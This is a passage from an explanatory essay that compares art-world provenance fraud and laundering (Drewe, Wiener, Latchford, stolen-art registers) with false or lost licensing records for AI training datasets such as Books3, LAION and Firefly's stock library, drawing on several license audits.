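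Both men pleaded guilty. Prosecutors wanted 12 to 18 months for Khan, but he received time served and three years of supervised release, according to a court reporter's blog post, *Indicted Art Fraudster Faisal Khan Pled and Got Time Served* (Lee, 2026). The court accepted Dere's plea in June 2026, and he agreed to a money judgment of $1,110,250.

State prosecutors in Manhattan, quoted in The Wild Hunt's *New York's Antiquities Trafficking Unit returns looted Roman artifacts to Turkey* (2025), allege that Fortuna and other galleries repeatedly gave the same name, Boris Mussienko, as a past owner. They also allege that another gallery claimed to have bought a marble head from Fortuna on a date two years before Fortuna existed.

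### False records in real archives

Unlike these forgers, who all gave their papers to the buyer, John Drewe put his where the buyer would go to check. In 1986 he answered a magazine advertisement in which the painter John Myatt offered "genuine fakes" for £150, and he began selling Myatt's pictures as the work of famous modern artists. According to The Art Newspaper, Drewe gained access to the archive of the Tate Gallery in London, to which he gave £20,000, and inserted photographs of the fakes into the records of two real galleries. At the National Art Library he swapped historic exhibition catalogs for forged ones that listed his paintings. The V&A, which houses the library, still holds a forged catalog that Drewe substituted for a genuine one in a bound volume.

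Myatt's fake Graham Sutherland gouache of the Crucifixion shows how much work Drewe put into a single picture. According to its false provenance, Sutherland gave it to an order of friars in London in 1956, the friars sold it in about 1965, and the Institute of Contemporary Arts exhibited it in 1967. The Art Newspaper (1999) explains that Drewe had tricked the real order into confirming the story and had altered the institute's records. A researcher who wrote to the friars and then visited the archive would have found the same false story in both places. The picture sold for only £1,437 at Christie's in 1993.

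A court convicted Drewe and Myatt of conspiracy to defraud, but that did not automatically correct the archives. A researcher who used one of the altered records in the meantime may have in good faith repeated its false history in their own work.

### The same steps with data

A data forger could follow each of these steps with much less effort. Many websites changed their terms or began blocking AI companies' crawlers from 2023 onward, so the seller would claim an earlier collection date. The past owner could be a bankrupt startup or a closed forum. The papers would be a dataset card and some consent forms, and the real element might be a published research paper or a well-known publisher's name. Even Drewe's trick is easier, because Git, the software that programmers use to record changes to files, lets users set the date on each change. A repository created this week can appear to have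 a five-year history.

There is less evidence that people actually do these things, and how much there is depends on which false statement they make. Uploaders certainly declare rights they lack, as with the MIT label on Books3 and many of the labels that auditors found too permissive. These examples establish false records, and in some cases laundering, but not forgery, because they don't show that anyone meant to deceive.

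In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The commission alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, and that the company had used faces from their photos to develop its own recognition technology. Everalbum made the false statement to its users rather than to a buyer, but if it had sold the images with an assurance that the users had agreed, the buyer would have held a false record of the consent that matters for training.

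The best evidence concerns machine-written text sold as human work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They recorded the workers' keystrokes to see who typed and who pasted, and trained a classifier to recognize summaries written by a language model. They estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers had used a model.

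The sample is small and the task suits a chatbot very well, so the figure shouldn't be carried over to all paid annotation. But it does show how an honest researcher can publish a false record. The worker earns more per hour by pasting in chatbot output, and the researcher, who paid for human writing and received something that reads like it, publishes a card that describes the summaries as human-written. A company that sells training data has a stronger motive to skip the humans deliberately, because it charges for their time. It may also want to hide a breach of contract, since several AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output.

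The closest equivalent of Mohamed's letter about the Ganesh would be a forged letter from a publisher granting permission to train on its books. No public prosecution seems to involve one, but that is only weak evidence that such forgeries don't happen. One of the world's richest museums accepted the coffin's papers, and the fraud came out only because prosecutors already had the looters' pictures. Data has no obvious counterpart to Manhattan's antiquities unit, and companies usually buy it under confidential contracts.

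### When a convincing document costs almost nothing

Some forgers in the art trade now use chatbots to write their documents. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurance brokers and loss adjusters, who examine claims for insurers, said they had seen AI-written invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity. One adjuster received dozens of certificates for a collection of decorative paintings. They looked convincing at first, but they gave the same description for different works. Other false papers seem to have been honest mistakes by owners who had asked a chatbot to find their pictures in historical records and received invented references. These anecdotes do not show how common the practice is.

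The adjuster caught the batch by noticing a repetition, as French police did when they connected the certificates for the Tutankhamun slab. Forgers used to repeat themselves because a new, plausible history takes hours to write. A chatbot can write a different one for every painting in seconds, so whoever made that batch repeated themselves out of carelessness. Comparing files will keep catching careless forgers, and a hosting platform is well placed to do it because it sees thousands of dataset cards. The method will probably catch fewer careful forgers each year.

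Mistakes like the one on the coffin's stamp are also easier to avoid now. The forgers had to know Egypt's official name in May 1971, and today they could ask a language model. Buyers can ask too, and a museum that checked every license with a good model would probably have caught this mistake. But a forger can run any test that relies on the document alone before a buyer does, and fix whatever errors it finds.

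Physical papers still give some protection, but only if the buyer examines the originals. Crowley's invoices failed partly because modern printers leave different marks from typewriters, which a chatbot can't change. The Met, however, bought the coffin on the basis of scans. Barford has likewise criticized the British Museum for relying on scans when it bought an Egyptian piece that had passed through two smugglers. A museum can refuse scans and ask for the originals, but a dataset card exists only as digital text, so there is no physical original to ask for.

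As forgery becomes easier, the likelihood ratio of a polished, consistent file moves toward 1. Such a file used to be evidence of a genuine origin because few forgers took the trouble to make one, and it becomes weaker evidence as more of them can.

Evidence that the forger didn't produce is more reliable. For the coffin, this included the dates in the looters' photographs and the Egyptian ministry's records, which the Met had asked to compare with the license. Drewe corrupted this kind of evidence too, but he had to give money to a museum and smuggle forged catalogs onto library shelves. The outside records for a dataset are mostly web pages and code repositories, which a forger can create from a computer.

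## Laundering through respected intermediaries

John Drewe had to smuggle his false records into the archives, but a seller can instead get an auction house, a publisher or a museum to write a new record that is true. If a catalog lists a bronze as lot 214, the auction house did offer it. Later buyers tend to assume that the house also looked into the bronze's origin and was satisfied, and the next institution relies on that assumption. After a few sales, the file may contain several accurate entries, none of which shows how the bronze came out of the ground.

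Few dealers rely on this alone, and the ones below also invented past owners or dates. But a buyer who checks the true entries will find them accurate, which makes the invented ones easier to believe.

### Straw buyers at auction

Nancy Wiener ran a Manhattan gallery of Asian art whose clients included the Metropolitan Museum. In December 2016 prosecutors filed a criminal complaint accusing her of, among other things, using straw purchases at auction houses to create sham ownership histories. In this kind of scheme, a straw buyer secretly bids on the seller's behalf.

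Suppose a dealer consigns a bronze with little documented history to an auction house. A friend bids with the dealer's money, wins at $100,000 and hands the bronze back. The auction house keeps perhaps $30,000 in buyer's and seller's fees, so the dealer has paid that much for a line of provenance with a date, a photograph and a lot number. The dealer can also quote a public price to the next customer. If that customer phones the auction house, the staff will correctly confirm the sale. The bronze's most recent source is now a famous auction house, with the smuggler one step further back.

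Auction houses ask for papers, but a seller turned down by one house can try another. KPBS (2016) reports the allegation that Wiener tried to consign 380 objects from her late mother's collection to Sotheby's without adequate documentation. Christie's sold the collection in March 2012, for a total of $12.8 million over 380 lots, according to The Art Newspaper. In 2012 Wiener also consigned to Christie's a sandstone dancing Ganesha that looters had taken from a temple in Madhya Pradesh in 2000. According to The Art Newspaper, she had made up a provenance for it, and the private collector who bought it later surrendered it to prosecutors. Many people would consider buying from such a well-known auction house a precaution.

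Wiener pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiracy and possession of stolen property. In *antiquities dealer pleads guilty for role in sale of looted items* (2021), Southeast Asian Archaeology reports that she admitted offering pieces with possible signs of looting, such as encrusted dirt, under false statements of provenance. She told the court that these statements helped sales by obscuring "the fact of their illegal export", according to ARCA's *Caveat Venditor takeaways during the guilty pleas* (2021). Because she pleaded guilty, the allegation about straw purchases was never tested at trial.

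### Latchford's books and Denver's adviser

Douglas Latchford, a British dealer in Bangkok, supplied museums and auction houses with art from the Khmer empire, the medieval state that built Angkor Wat. US prosecutors indicted him in 2019, alleging that he provided letters of provenance in the name of one collector and kept producing them after the man died in about 2001, while assuring customers that the collector was still alive (*Antiquities Dealer Charged With Trafficking In Looted Cambodian Artifacts*, U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York).

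Latchford also sent goods through other people. In 2005 he sold a Manhattan dealer a 12th-century standing Buddha, which still had earth on it, for $90,000. He first shipped it to a collector in Singapore and told him to invoice it again on his own letterhead, "mentioning it has been in your collection for the past 12 years". The collector did so, and described the Buddha as a 17th-century figure from Laos, which kept it clear of a US embargo on Khmer antiquities. Because the Buddha really had come from Singapore, the shipping records matched the false invoice.

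Latchford wrote three books on Khmer art with Emma Bunker, an American art historian. ARCA's *From Skanda Trust to Singapore* (2026) describes how the books printed photographs of pieces with little or no documented history alongside famous museum holdings. The 2011 volume, *Khmer Bronzes*, credits many pieces to "Skanda Trust", which was then three months old and which investigators now link to Latchford. One of them, a small bronze of the monkey general Hanuman, entered a Singapore museum's collection in about 2014. Nobody has shown that it was looted, but its appearance in the book is not evidence against looting.

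Dealers list publications in an object's file because buyers take them as a sign of quality and scholarly acceptance. According to *Revelations in Cambodia looting scandal name 'scholar' at Denver Art Museum* (D'Arcy, 2023), Latchford got high prices for works with bogus provenances that appeared in his books. The complaint against Wiener describes the same method. She allegedly bought a bronze Buddha for $500,000, arranged for it to appear in a 2011 book, and was asking $1.5 million when investigators seized it.

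The Denver Art Museum had further reason to trust Latchford, because Bunker was its volunteer research consultant and sat on its board for five years. In 2000 Latchford sold the museum a sandstone sculpture of the goddess Prajnaparamita. He claimed to have bought it in June 1999 from the collector in whose name he wrote letters. The collector had supposedly acquired it in Vietnam in the 1960s. But Latchford also gave the museum records indicating that the sculpture had traveled from his home in Bangkok to London in 1994.

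A careful museum would ask a specialist about such a contradiction, but the Denver museum's specialist was Latchford's co-author. In the same office's *Looted Cambodian Antiquities In Denver Museum Are Subject Of Forfeiture Action*, prosecutors allege that the scholar, whom they do not name, repeatedly vouched for the histories of pieces Latchford was trying to sell. The Denver Post later identified the scholar as Bunker. A former Khmer Rouge member who had led about 450 looters recognized the museum's Prajnaparamita and three of its other pieces from photographs.

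Bunker gave the museum many objects. Akers (2024) reports in *Denver Art Museum to return 11 artefacts connected to smuggler Douglas Latchford* that all 11 pieces the museum agreed to return that year were her donations. Five of them had appeared in the 2004 book by Bunker and Latchford. A curator looking at one of these five would have found three apparent reasons for confidence (a publication, an expert and a donor of good standing) that all led back to Bunker and Latchford.

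Latchford died in 2020, and the court dismissed his indictment. In 2023 his estate agreed, without admitting liability, to forfeit $12 million and a bronze statue of the goddess Durga, according to ICE's *$12M settlement announced of civil forfeiture action* (2023). Prosecutors never charged Bunker, who died in 2021. Her daughter told reporters that the allegations did not fit the woman she knew. The Denver Art Museum (2022) said it was "deeply troubled" and that it had approached Cambodian officials itself soon after the indictment.

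Researchers in Cambodia and Thailand now use the books' photographs to trace missing objects, so a launderer who publishes a piece to raise its price also gives investigators a picture of it.

### Time in a museum

A museum can make an object seem respectable by displaying it, even without buying it. Bradley Gordon, the lawyer leading Cambodia's efforts to recover its antiquities, called Denver the "laundromat" of the antiquities dealer Douglas Latchford. Axios' *Denver Art Museum reckons with past ties to illegal art dealers* (2022) quotes him as saying that Latchford could tell buyers there must be no problem with the pieces, since museums had shown them. Under the ethics code of the International Council of Museums, members should avoid displaying objects of questionable origin because, as ARCA quotes it, display "can be seen to condone and contribute to the illicit trade".

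Display does expose an object to people who might recognize it, and museum staff sometimes raise the alarm. The Met told the Lebanese authorities about a marble bull's head lent by the collector Michael Steinhardt before prosecutors seized it, according to The Art Newspaper. But this can take decades. In 1991 Steinhardt paid $2.6 million for a silver drinking vessel shaped like a stag's head, which had surfaced without provenance after heavy looting around Milas in Turkey. He lent it to the Met in March 1993. It was still there when the Manhattan District Attorney's Office acted more than two decades later, according to Public Now (2022), which carries a copy of the official press release. A scholar in Milas who had never seen the stag's head would have had no reason to look for it in New York.

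### Certificates from stolen-art databases

In 2005 the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto wanted to buy a red sandstone Seated Buddha, carved in northern India in the second century, from Wiener. A curator, Deepali Dewan, phoned Donald Stadtner, the expert who had authenticated it for the gallery. He told her he believed that it had left India illegally and that its ownership history was phony, and the museum declined to buy it.

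Wiener then offered the Buddha to the National Gallery of Australia, which bought it for $1.08 million. Chasing Aphrodite's *The Kushan Buddhas* (2015) reports that the gallery had on file a certificate of ownership dated 1985 and signed by Ian Donaldson, an Englishman who had supposedly bought the Buddha in Hong Kong in the 1960s. Wiener added a signed promise to refund the price if the provenance proved false. Stadtner's report was also on file, but nobody from the gallery contacted him until 2014. The gallery's one outside check was a certificate from the Art Loss Register, stating that the Buddha was not in its database of stolen objects.

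The register is a private company that holds more than 700,000 listings, according to Gartstein (2025). Theft victims report their losses to it, and buyers pay for a search. Article 4(4) of the 1995 UNIDROIT Convention, a treaty on the return of stolen cultural objects, requires courts to consider whether a buyer consulted "any reasonably accessible register of stolen cultural objects". A certificate can therefore help a buyer in court even if it contains almost no information about the object.

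Finding no match in a database of stolen art provides almost no assurance about an antiquity from a secret dig, such as Nedjemankh's coffin, because only the looters know there is anything to report. Blue Shield's *due diligence*, guidance from an organization that protects heritage in conflicts, makes the same point about all such databases. The Buddha's certificate included a note that the database did not cover illegally exported objects unless someone had reported them stolen.

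If 1,000 honestly owned antiquities go through a search and 5 match a listing because of some old dispute, the other 995 get a certificate. A search of 1,000 antiquities that looters dug up last year would produce 1,000 certificates. The likelihood ratio is 0.995 / 1, so a certificate gives a buyer almost no evidence about whether an antiquity was looted.

The same search is more informative for a painting stolen from a house. If owners report 70 percent of such thefts and the search finds 90 percent of those reported, it catches 63 percent of stolen paintings and the other 37 percent get certificates. The ratio is then 0.995 / 0.37, or about 2.7. Looting Matters' *The Art Loss Register* (2008) makes this distinction between a vase from an unknown tomb and a bronze missing from a museum, and suggests that the certificate's wording should reflect it.

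Burns (2015) found in *Stolen art?* that Subhash Kapoor's gallery also obtained certificates for stolen objects, and that museums relied on them. The register's lawyer replied that none of the objects was in its database, that some of the histories Kapoor supplied were false, and that a search does not excuse a buyer from further checks. This is a fair description of what the company sells, and with about 360,000 searches a year, it could hardly have investigated each one.

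The Art Loss Register has since tightened its rules. By 2010 it had stopped issuing certificates for certain antiquities searches, according to Looting Matters' *art loss register and antiquities* (2010). Under its *Guidelines and requirements for submitting searches of ancient, Asian and ethnographic art*, the company now asks for documented provenance from before 2000. Without it, the company may say whether the object is in the database but will not issue a certificate. A witness who supports the history must have no family or financial tie to the parties and must agree to be named on the certificate. These rules should stop a smuggler who has no papers, but a false certificate of ownership dated 1985 would still meet the date requirement.

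The Australian gallery eventually returned the Buddha to India, and prosecutors found that Ian Donaldson was named as the past owner of another of Wiener's Buddhas. Dewan's phone call was a far better test than the certificate, because Stadtner knew something about this statue and the seller had not prepared him to repeat the story.

Dataset users do a weaker version of the same search when they are reassured that a popular dataset is still online. The absence of a takedown notice shows only that no rights holder has both noticed the data and objected. Most authors whose books were in Books3 could not have noticed for years, because the dataset had no public list of titles.

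### Books3, hop by hop

In 2020 the developer Shawn Presser converted the books in the pirate library Bibliotik to plain text and published them as Books3. He wanted independent developers to have the kind of data that large companies had. Others then included the books in larger collections, each with its own name and page.

| Dataset or model | Who made it | What its documentation showed about the books |
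|---|---|---|
| The Pile (end of 2020) | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | Books3 was one of 22 parts and about 12 percent of the total size; the paper named Bibliotik |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Meta | Training data included the Books3 section of The Pile, which Meta called "publicly available" |
| RedPajama (April 2023) | Together, an AI company, and partners | A reconstruction of Meta's recipe; for the books' license, a link to the Books3 page |
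| SlimPajama (June 2023) | Cerebras, a chip company | RedPajama with duplicates and poor text removed; books were about 4 percent |
| SlimLM (2024) | Adobe, the maker of Photoshop | Trained on SlimPajama |

The table contains almost no false statements. EleutherAI openly named its source, and Meta was right that anyone could download The Pile, though that doesn't show its contents were lawfully shared. Together told users to consult the license of each part. A user who did so for the books would have reached a Hugging Face page with an MIT label. That label was the one plain falsehood in the chain, and everyone else passed it along by reference.

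Books become harder to notice when they are absorbed into a larger dataset, even if nobody hides them. A developer who reads that a dataset contains 627 billion tokens of cleaned web pages, code, encyclopedia text and books has little reason to ask about the books, which make up 4 percent of it.

The last step is relicensing. Jewitt and colleagues observe that models trained on Books3, including Anthropic's Claude, LLaMA and BloombergGPT, were released under their makers' own terms, which replaced even the wrong label. Terms are lost in copying so often that share-alike conditions survive from dataset to application in under 5 percent of the chains they traced.

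In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, forced the withdrawal of Books3. By then The Pile, RedPajama and SlimPajama also contained the text, and removing it from one page did not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Jewitt and colleagues count 2,139 applications downstream of The Pile alone.

In December 2025 Elizabeth Lyon, an Oregon author of writing guides, filed a proposed class action against Adobe. Her complaint alleges that SlimPajama is a derivative copy of RedPajama and therefore contains Books3, including her books, and that Adobe copied them when it trained SlimLM. Adobe's paper on SlimLM names SlimPajama as the training data, and RedPajama and SlimPajama both have documented sources. So the lineage is much easier to establish than the legal consequences, which depend on whether Adobe has a fair use defense. In *Bartz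 v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but not acquiring and keeping pirated copies, so Lyon has reason to focus on the copy of SlimPajama that Adobe downloaded.

Adobe may well have believed that SlimPajama was safe, since it was a popular dataset from an established company and had an open license on its front page. A researcher would have had to read back through three sets of public documentation to find Bibliotik, which would have taken perhaps an hour. A phone call from the Australian gallery to Stadtner would have taken even less time.

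### From research to commercial use

The writer Andy Baio called a related practice "AI data laundering" in 2022. A university or nonprofit collects copyrighted material for research, which the law treats leniently. A company, which has often paid for some of the work, then trains a commercial model on the collection. Baio's main example was LAION, a German nonprofit that compiled links and captions for more than five billion images from the web. Stability AI helped fund LAION and provided the computing power to train the image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's data.

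LAION disclosed the limits of what it published. It put an open license on its list of links but stated that the images remained under their own copyright. It also recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for finished industrial products. A user who saw only the license label would have missed these caveats.

There are good reasons to treat researchers generously. A university group that studies how newspapers cover climate change, or how face recognition fails on darker skin, cannot ask a million people for permission, and other researchers need the same data to check its results. Outsiders can also inspect public datasets. Authors learned that their books were in Books3 because a journalist could download it and match the titles, which outsiders cannot do with a company's private scrape. If the law punished nonprofits for publishing datasets, much of the evidence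 about training data would disappear.

Commercial reuse can also be lawful. European copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers research organizations, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out. A company that trains on pages whose owners have not opted out may therefore be acting lawfully, whoever collected the pages.

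The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception to copyright, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. The first court considered it irrelevant that companies could also use the dataset, because LAION had published it free of charge. It also found no proof that Stability AI both controlled LAION and got preferential access to its results, which together would have disqualified the nonprofit from the exception.

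This is a sensible ruling about LAION, but it doesn't settle the legal position of a company that downloads the data. An exception protects a particular user with a particular purpose, and unlike a license, it doesn't pass to others with the files. British law is explicit about this. A researcher may copy works for non-commercial analysis, but passing the copy to someone else without the owner's permission infringes copyright.

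The rights holder's opt-out gets lost. If a photo agency reserves its rights against commercial mining, a university may still copy the pictures under Article 3. When a company then trains on the university's copy, the agency's reservation may be missing from the files, and the company will see only a dataset from a respected university. A company that collected the pictures itself would at least have encountered the notice on the agency's site. The research route therefore does the most harm when the nonprofit drops the reservations during collection, which it could avoid by recording them beside each item.

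### Contributor marketplaces

A company can buy training data from a marketplace. Stock-image sites have long paid photographers and illustrators for pictures, and some now license their libraries for AI training or train their own models on them. Newer sites pay people for recordings of their voices or videos of household chores. Contributors accept terms in which they promise that they hold the rights. The marketplace can then truthfully describe the whole collection as licensed, although it has usually checked little more than that the promise was made.

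Contributors have an incentive to break it, because they are paid by the item and a picture taken from someone else's website earns as much as an original. Once the picture is in the library, its recorded history begins with the contributor's account, much as the Buddha's began with the Singapore collector's letterhead. The marketplace may know no more about where the picture came from than the buyer does.

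Adobe's image generator Firefly shows that licensed training data can include images made with a model trained on scraped art. Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023 as safe for commercial use because it had trained the model on its stock library, openly licensed work and public-domain material. Adobe promoted the stock library as an alternative to scraping, but the library also accepted AI-made pictures. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of Firefly's training images were AI-made, some of them with the rival generator Midjourney. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had told Forbes in 2022 that the company had not sought consent from living artists or from owners of copyrighted work.

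Adobe answered that every picture in its library, including the small AI-made share, went through moderation to keep out trademarks, recognizable characters and references to artists' names. This check did not address the complaint, because moderators cannot tell from an AI-made picture which paintings its generator learned from. The moderation does make Firefly less likely to produce recognizable characters, which is probably what most of its customers care about.

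How tainted those images are is debatable. A generated landscape usually isn't a copy of any one painting, and if training Midjourney was lawful, its output may be harmless. The license is more doubtful, because US law gives no copyright to an image that a machine made without human authorship. Some of the contributors who licensed such pictures to Adobe may therefore have had no rights to license.

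## How licenses are lost and replaced as datasets are copied

Many of the datasets AI developers use are free to download, and third parties have copied them from one hosting page to another. Anyone who makes a copy can leave the license blank or enter a different one. Since 2023, several teams have measured how often this happens by comparing the license on a copy with the one at its source.

These audits are the best evidence about false provenance records for data, because they cover thousands of datasets and other researchers can repeat them. But an auditor who sees that a license changed between two pages usually can't tell whether the change broke the law, because that often depends on unsettled questions about AI training.

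### Labels compared with the authors' own licenses

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, released the first large audit of dataset licensing in 2023. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Hosting pages have changed since the audit, so its figures describe the labels of 2023.

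Mahari and colleagues examined the 1,858 finetuning datasets they found in 44 popular collections. Annotators first gathered every license listed for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (an index of research papers and datasets that closed in 2025), in the research paper and in the collection itself. Then they looked for a license that the dataset's creators had given to the data and not just to the accompanying code. They accepted a GitHub license only if the repository connected it to the data, and a Hugging Face label only if the creators had uploaded the page themselves. If a dataset had several licenses, they used the strictest.

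On each of the three hosting sites, about 70 percent of the datasets had no usable license listed. After the annotators searched for licenses, 31 percent still had no usable one. They found a license elsewhere for 894 of the 1,289 datasets whose license was blank on Hugging Face, so most of these datasets had a license that whoever made the listing had not copied over.

The other 569 datasets had a definite label on Hugging Face, and for 309 of them (54 percent) the annotators reached a different result. For 175 of the 309, the annotators found no license from the creators, so the correct label is unknown. For the other 134, the label put the dataset in a different category from the license the annotators found, usually a looser one.

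The annotators thought the usual cause was volunteers mistaking the license on the code for one on the data. Software can make a similar mistake with web pages. When Kandpal and colleagues built their openly licensed text collection, they used software to search 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons notice. The software also kept pages where the notice applied only to a photograph and the article was under ordinary copyright, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and dropped any where the license did not cover everything.

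### What a Hugging Face label was worth

The published counts are detailed enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for a real provenance record. This table groups non-commercial and academic-only licenses together because neither lets a company use the data in a product.

| License the annotators found | Datasets | Hugging Face label allowed commercial use | Label was blank | Label restricted use |
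|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| No license found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 1,289 | 107 |

Of the 462 datasets whose Hugging Face label allowed commercial use, the creators had allowed it for 176, or 38 percent. The share in the whole sample was 46 percent, so a developer looking for datasets to use commercially would have done slightly better by picking at random than by relying on the labels.

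The likelihood ratio compares how often the label appeared on datasets that allowed commercial use with how often it appeared on datasets that restricted it:

$$\frac{176/856}{122/432} \approx \frac{0.206}{0.282} \approx 0.73$$

Leaving aside the datasets with no license, the odds that a dataset allowed commercial use were about 2 to 1 (856 to 432). Among datasets labeled as allowing it, the odds were only about 1.4 to 1 (176 to 122), while among those with a blank label they were about 3 to 1 (677 to 217).

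The ratio doesn't change much with how the datasets with no license are counted. It is 0.72 if they count as restricted and 0.84 if they count as free to use.

A bigger problem is that the annotators counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial license. The terms forbid customers to develop competing models with the output of OpenAI's models, and they were the second most common "license" in the sample, at 12 percent. But they are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, and Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that they may not bind a third party who merely downloads the output. So in some of the 122 cases where the label looked too generous, the dataset's creators may have chosen a permissive license that the annotators then overrode with OpenAI's terms. If about 30 of the 122 were like this, and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 1.

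The datasets are also less independent than their number implies. Five collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858, and the audit did not remove duplicates. If one careless uploader mislabeled many datasets in a collection, the same mistake counts many times. A ratio of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence that the label pointed the wrong way, but good evidence that it gave a buyer very little information.

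The same calculation gives very different results for the other two sites. On Papers with Code, 313 of the 351 datasets labeled as commercial allowed commercial use (89 percent), and the likelihood ratio is about 23. On GitHub, 349 of 519 did (67 percent), and the ratio is about 3. All three sites had about the same share of blanks, so the difference comes from how carefully people filled in the rest. Some of it may also come from the method, because the annotators accepted license links on Papers with Code if they could trace them to the data's creators. In those cases, the site's label necessarily matched the "correct" answer.

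The annotators also accepted the licenses that creators gave their own datasets, without asking whether, for instance, a university team that had collected Reddit posts had the right to license them. Mahari and colleagues note that most developers seem to assume they alone own the datasets they make.

### Terms that come from the sources

A follow-up paper, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,916 datasets, nearly all of them text, back through papers, websites and repositories. It recorded each dataset's own license and the terms of its sources, including those of any AI model that had generated the material.

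By amount of content, the datasets' own licenses restricted commercial use of 21 percent of the text, 26 percent of the speech and 33 percent of the video. When Longpre and colleagues also counted restrictions from the sources, the shares rose to 99.8 percent, 78 percent and 99 percent. For text, this was often because some of it was written by an AI model whose terms restrict competing uses. For speech and video, the material often came from YouTube or another website whose terms limit its use.

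A developer who took every such term seriously would have almost no public finetuning text to use. Few developers do, and they have some justification, because a website's terms are an agreement with its visitors, and a developer who downloads a finished dataset from Hugging Face may never have visited the site. But the people in the videos or their employers still hold copyright, which the dataset's license can't remove. The 99.8 percent figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share of text with a problem.

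LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean electronics group, automated this kind of tracing with a system called NEXUS. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,612 datasets, made up of the 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face in September 2024 and 612 from the Data Provenance Initiative's collections. An AI agent read each dataset's pages, listed the datasets, websites, models and software that had gone into it, and then did the same for each of those. It found another 13,817 sources this way. Most datasets that had sources had chains of them two or three steps deep, but one had a chain of 16.

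Of the items the agent examined, 5,534 had sources of their own, and 2,852 of those had licenses that seemed to allow commercial use. After LG's researchers took the sources into account, only 605 of the 2,852 (21 percent) were still safe enough by the company's standards. One that failed was UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of chatbot answers graded by GPT-4. It has an MIT license label and did well when assessed without its sources, but it fell into the highest risk class because some of its contents came from GPT-4 and Common Crawl.

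LG's scoring makes such falls very likely. The researchers scored every source from 1 to 5 on 14 questions, such as whether the license allows modification and whether the data includes personal information. On each question, a dataset got the lowest score that it or any of its sources had received, so a dataset with 20 excellent sources and one bad one scores as badly as the bad one.

Rejecting a dataset if any of its sources is unacceptable is a sensible rule for a legal department, since one infringing source can be enough for a lawsuit. But large datasets almost always fail under this rule. If each source independently has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable, a dataset with 10 sources passes about 35 percent of the time, and one with 21 passes about 11 percent of the time.

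LG also counted vague descriptions, such as "a collection of books gathered from websites", as scraping of copyrighted works. A developer who relies on fair use or on Europe's data-mining exceptions would accept many datasets that LG rejected. The agent's lists of sources matched the lawyers' agreed answers about 81 percent of the time, so its errors will have made some datasets look safer or riskier than they were.

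LG's researchers also examined 25,266 direct links between a dataset or other item and something it was built from. In 9,905 of them (39 percent), the redistribution appeared to break the source's terms, a result that depends less on the scoring. Usually the source did not permit redistribution at all, but in 1,637 cases the copier had ignored a condition such as share-alike.

### From models to applications

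Licenses can also change when a developer trains a model or builds it into an application. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have published three audits of these later steps. The audits share a method and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mention any of the 9,112 most-liked models, then analyzed the code to check that each program loads the model and doesn't just name it in a comment. This left about 136,000 projects. They then compared the licenses at each step, from dataset to model and from model to project.

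Only 3.9 percent of links from share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike license, and 20.7 percent of links from non-commercial datasets led to a model with a non-commercial license. Most of the other links from these datasets led to permissively licensed models. Permissive licenses were kept much more often, in 82.8 percent of links.

Jewitt and colleagues also used a table of rules to decide which pairs of licenses conflict. They found conflicts in 17.5 percent of the links from dataset to model and 35.5 percent of the links from model to project. The often-quoted 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on the rules. For the same links, the rate is 3.2 percent with a table that the European Commission publishes and 1.1 percent with one from an earlier academic study.

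Nearly all of the difference comes from licenses written for AI models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma licenses. These often forbid certain uses, like surveillance, and require anyone who shares the model to include the same terms. Older tables, written for ordinary software, leave out this requirement. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict when a project uses a Llama model but has only a permissive license. Such cases make up 85 percent of conflicts at this step, and without them the rate would be about 5 percent.

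Not all of these projects clearly break the rules. Many contain no copy of the model, only a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The Gemma license requires you to give a copy of the agreement to anyone who receives the model from you, and a programmer who writes that line arguably hasn't given anyone the model. The project's MIT license also covers only the programmer's own code. But a company that installs the project and reads only its license won't learn that using the model for surveillance is prohibited.

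More users may soon face this problem. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), downloads on Hugging Face have been shifting from models that anyone may use freely to models with acceptable-use policies.

The Queen's researchers' software found a compatible license for the project in 86.4 percent of the conflicts at the model-to-project step, so the developer could have complied in those cases by choosing a different license. The remaining conflicts include models trained on non-commercial data, and changing the license label does not make those models safe for a business to use.

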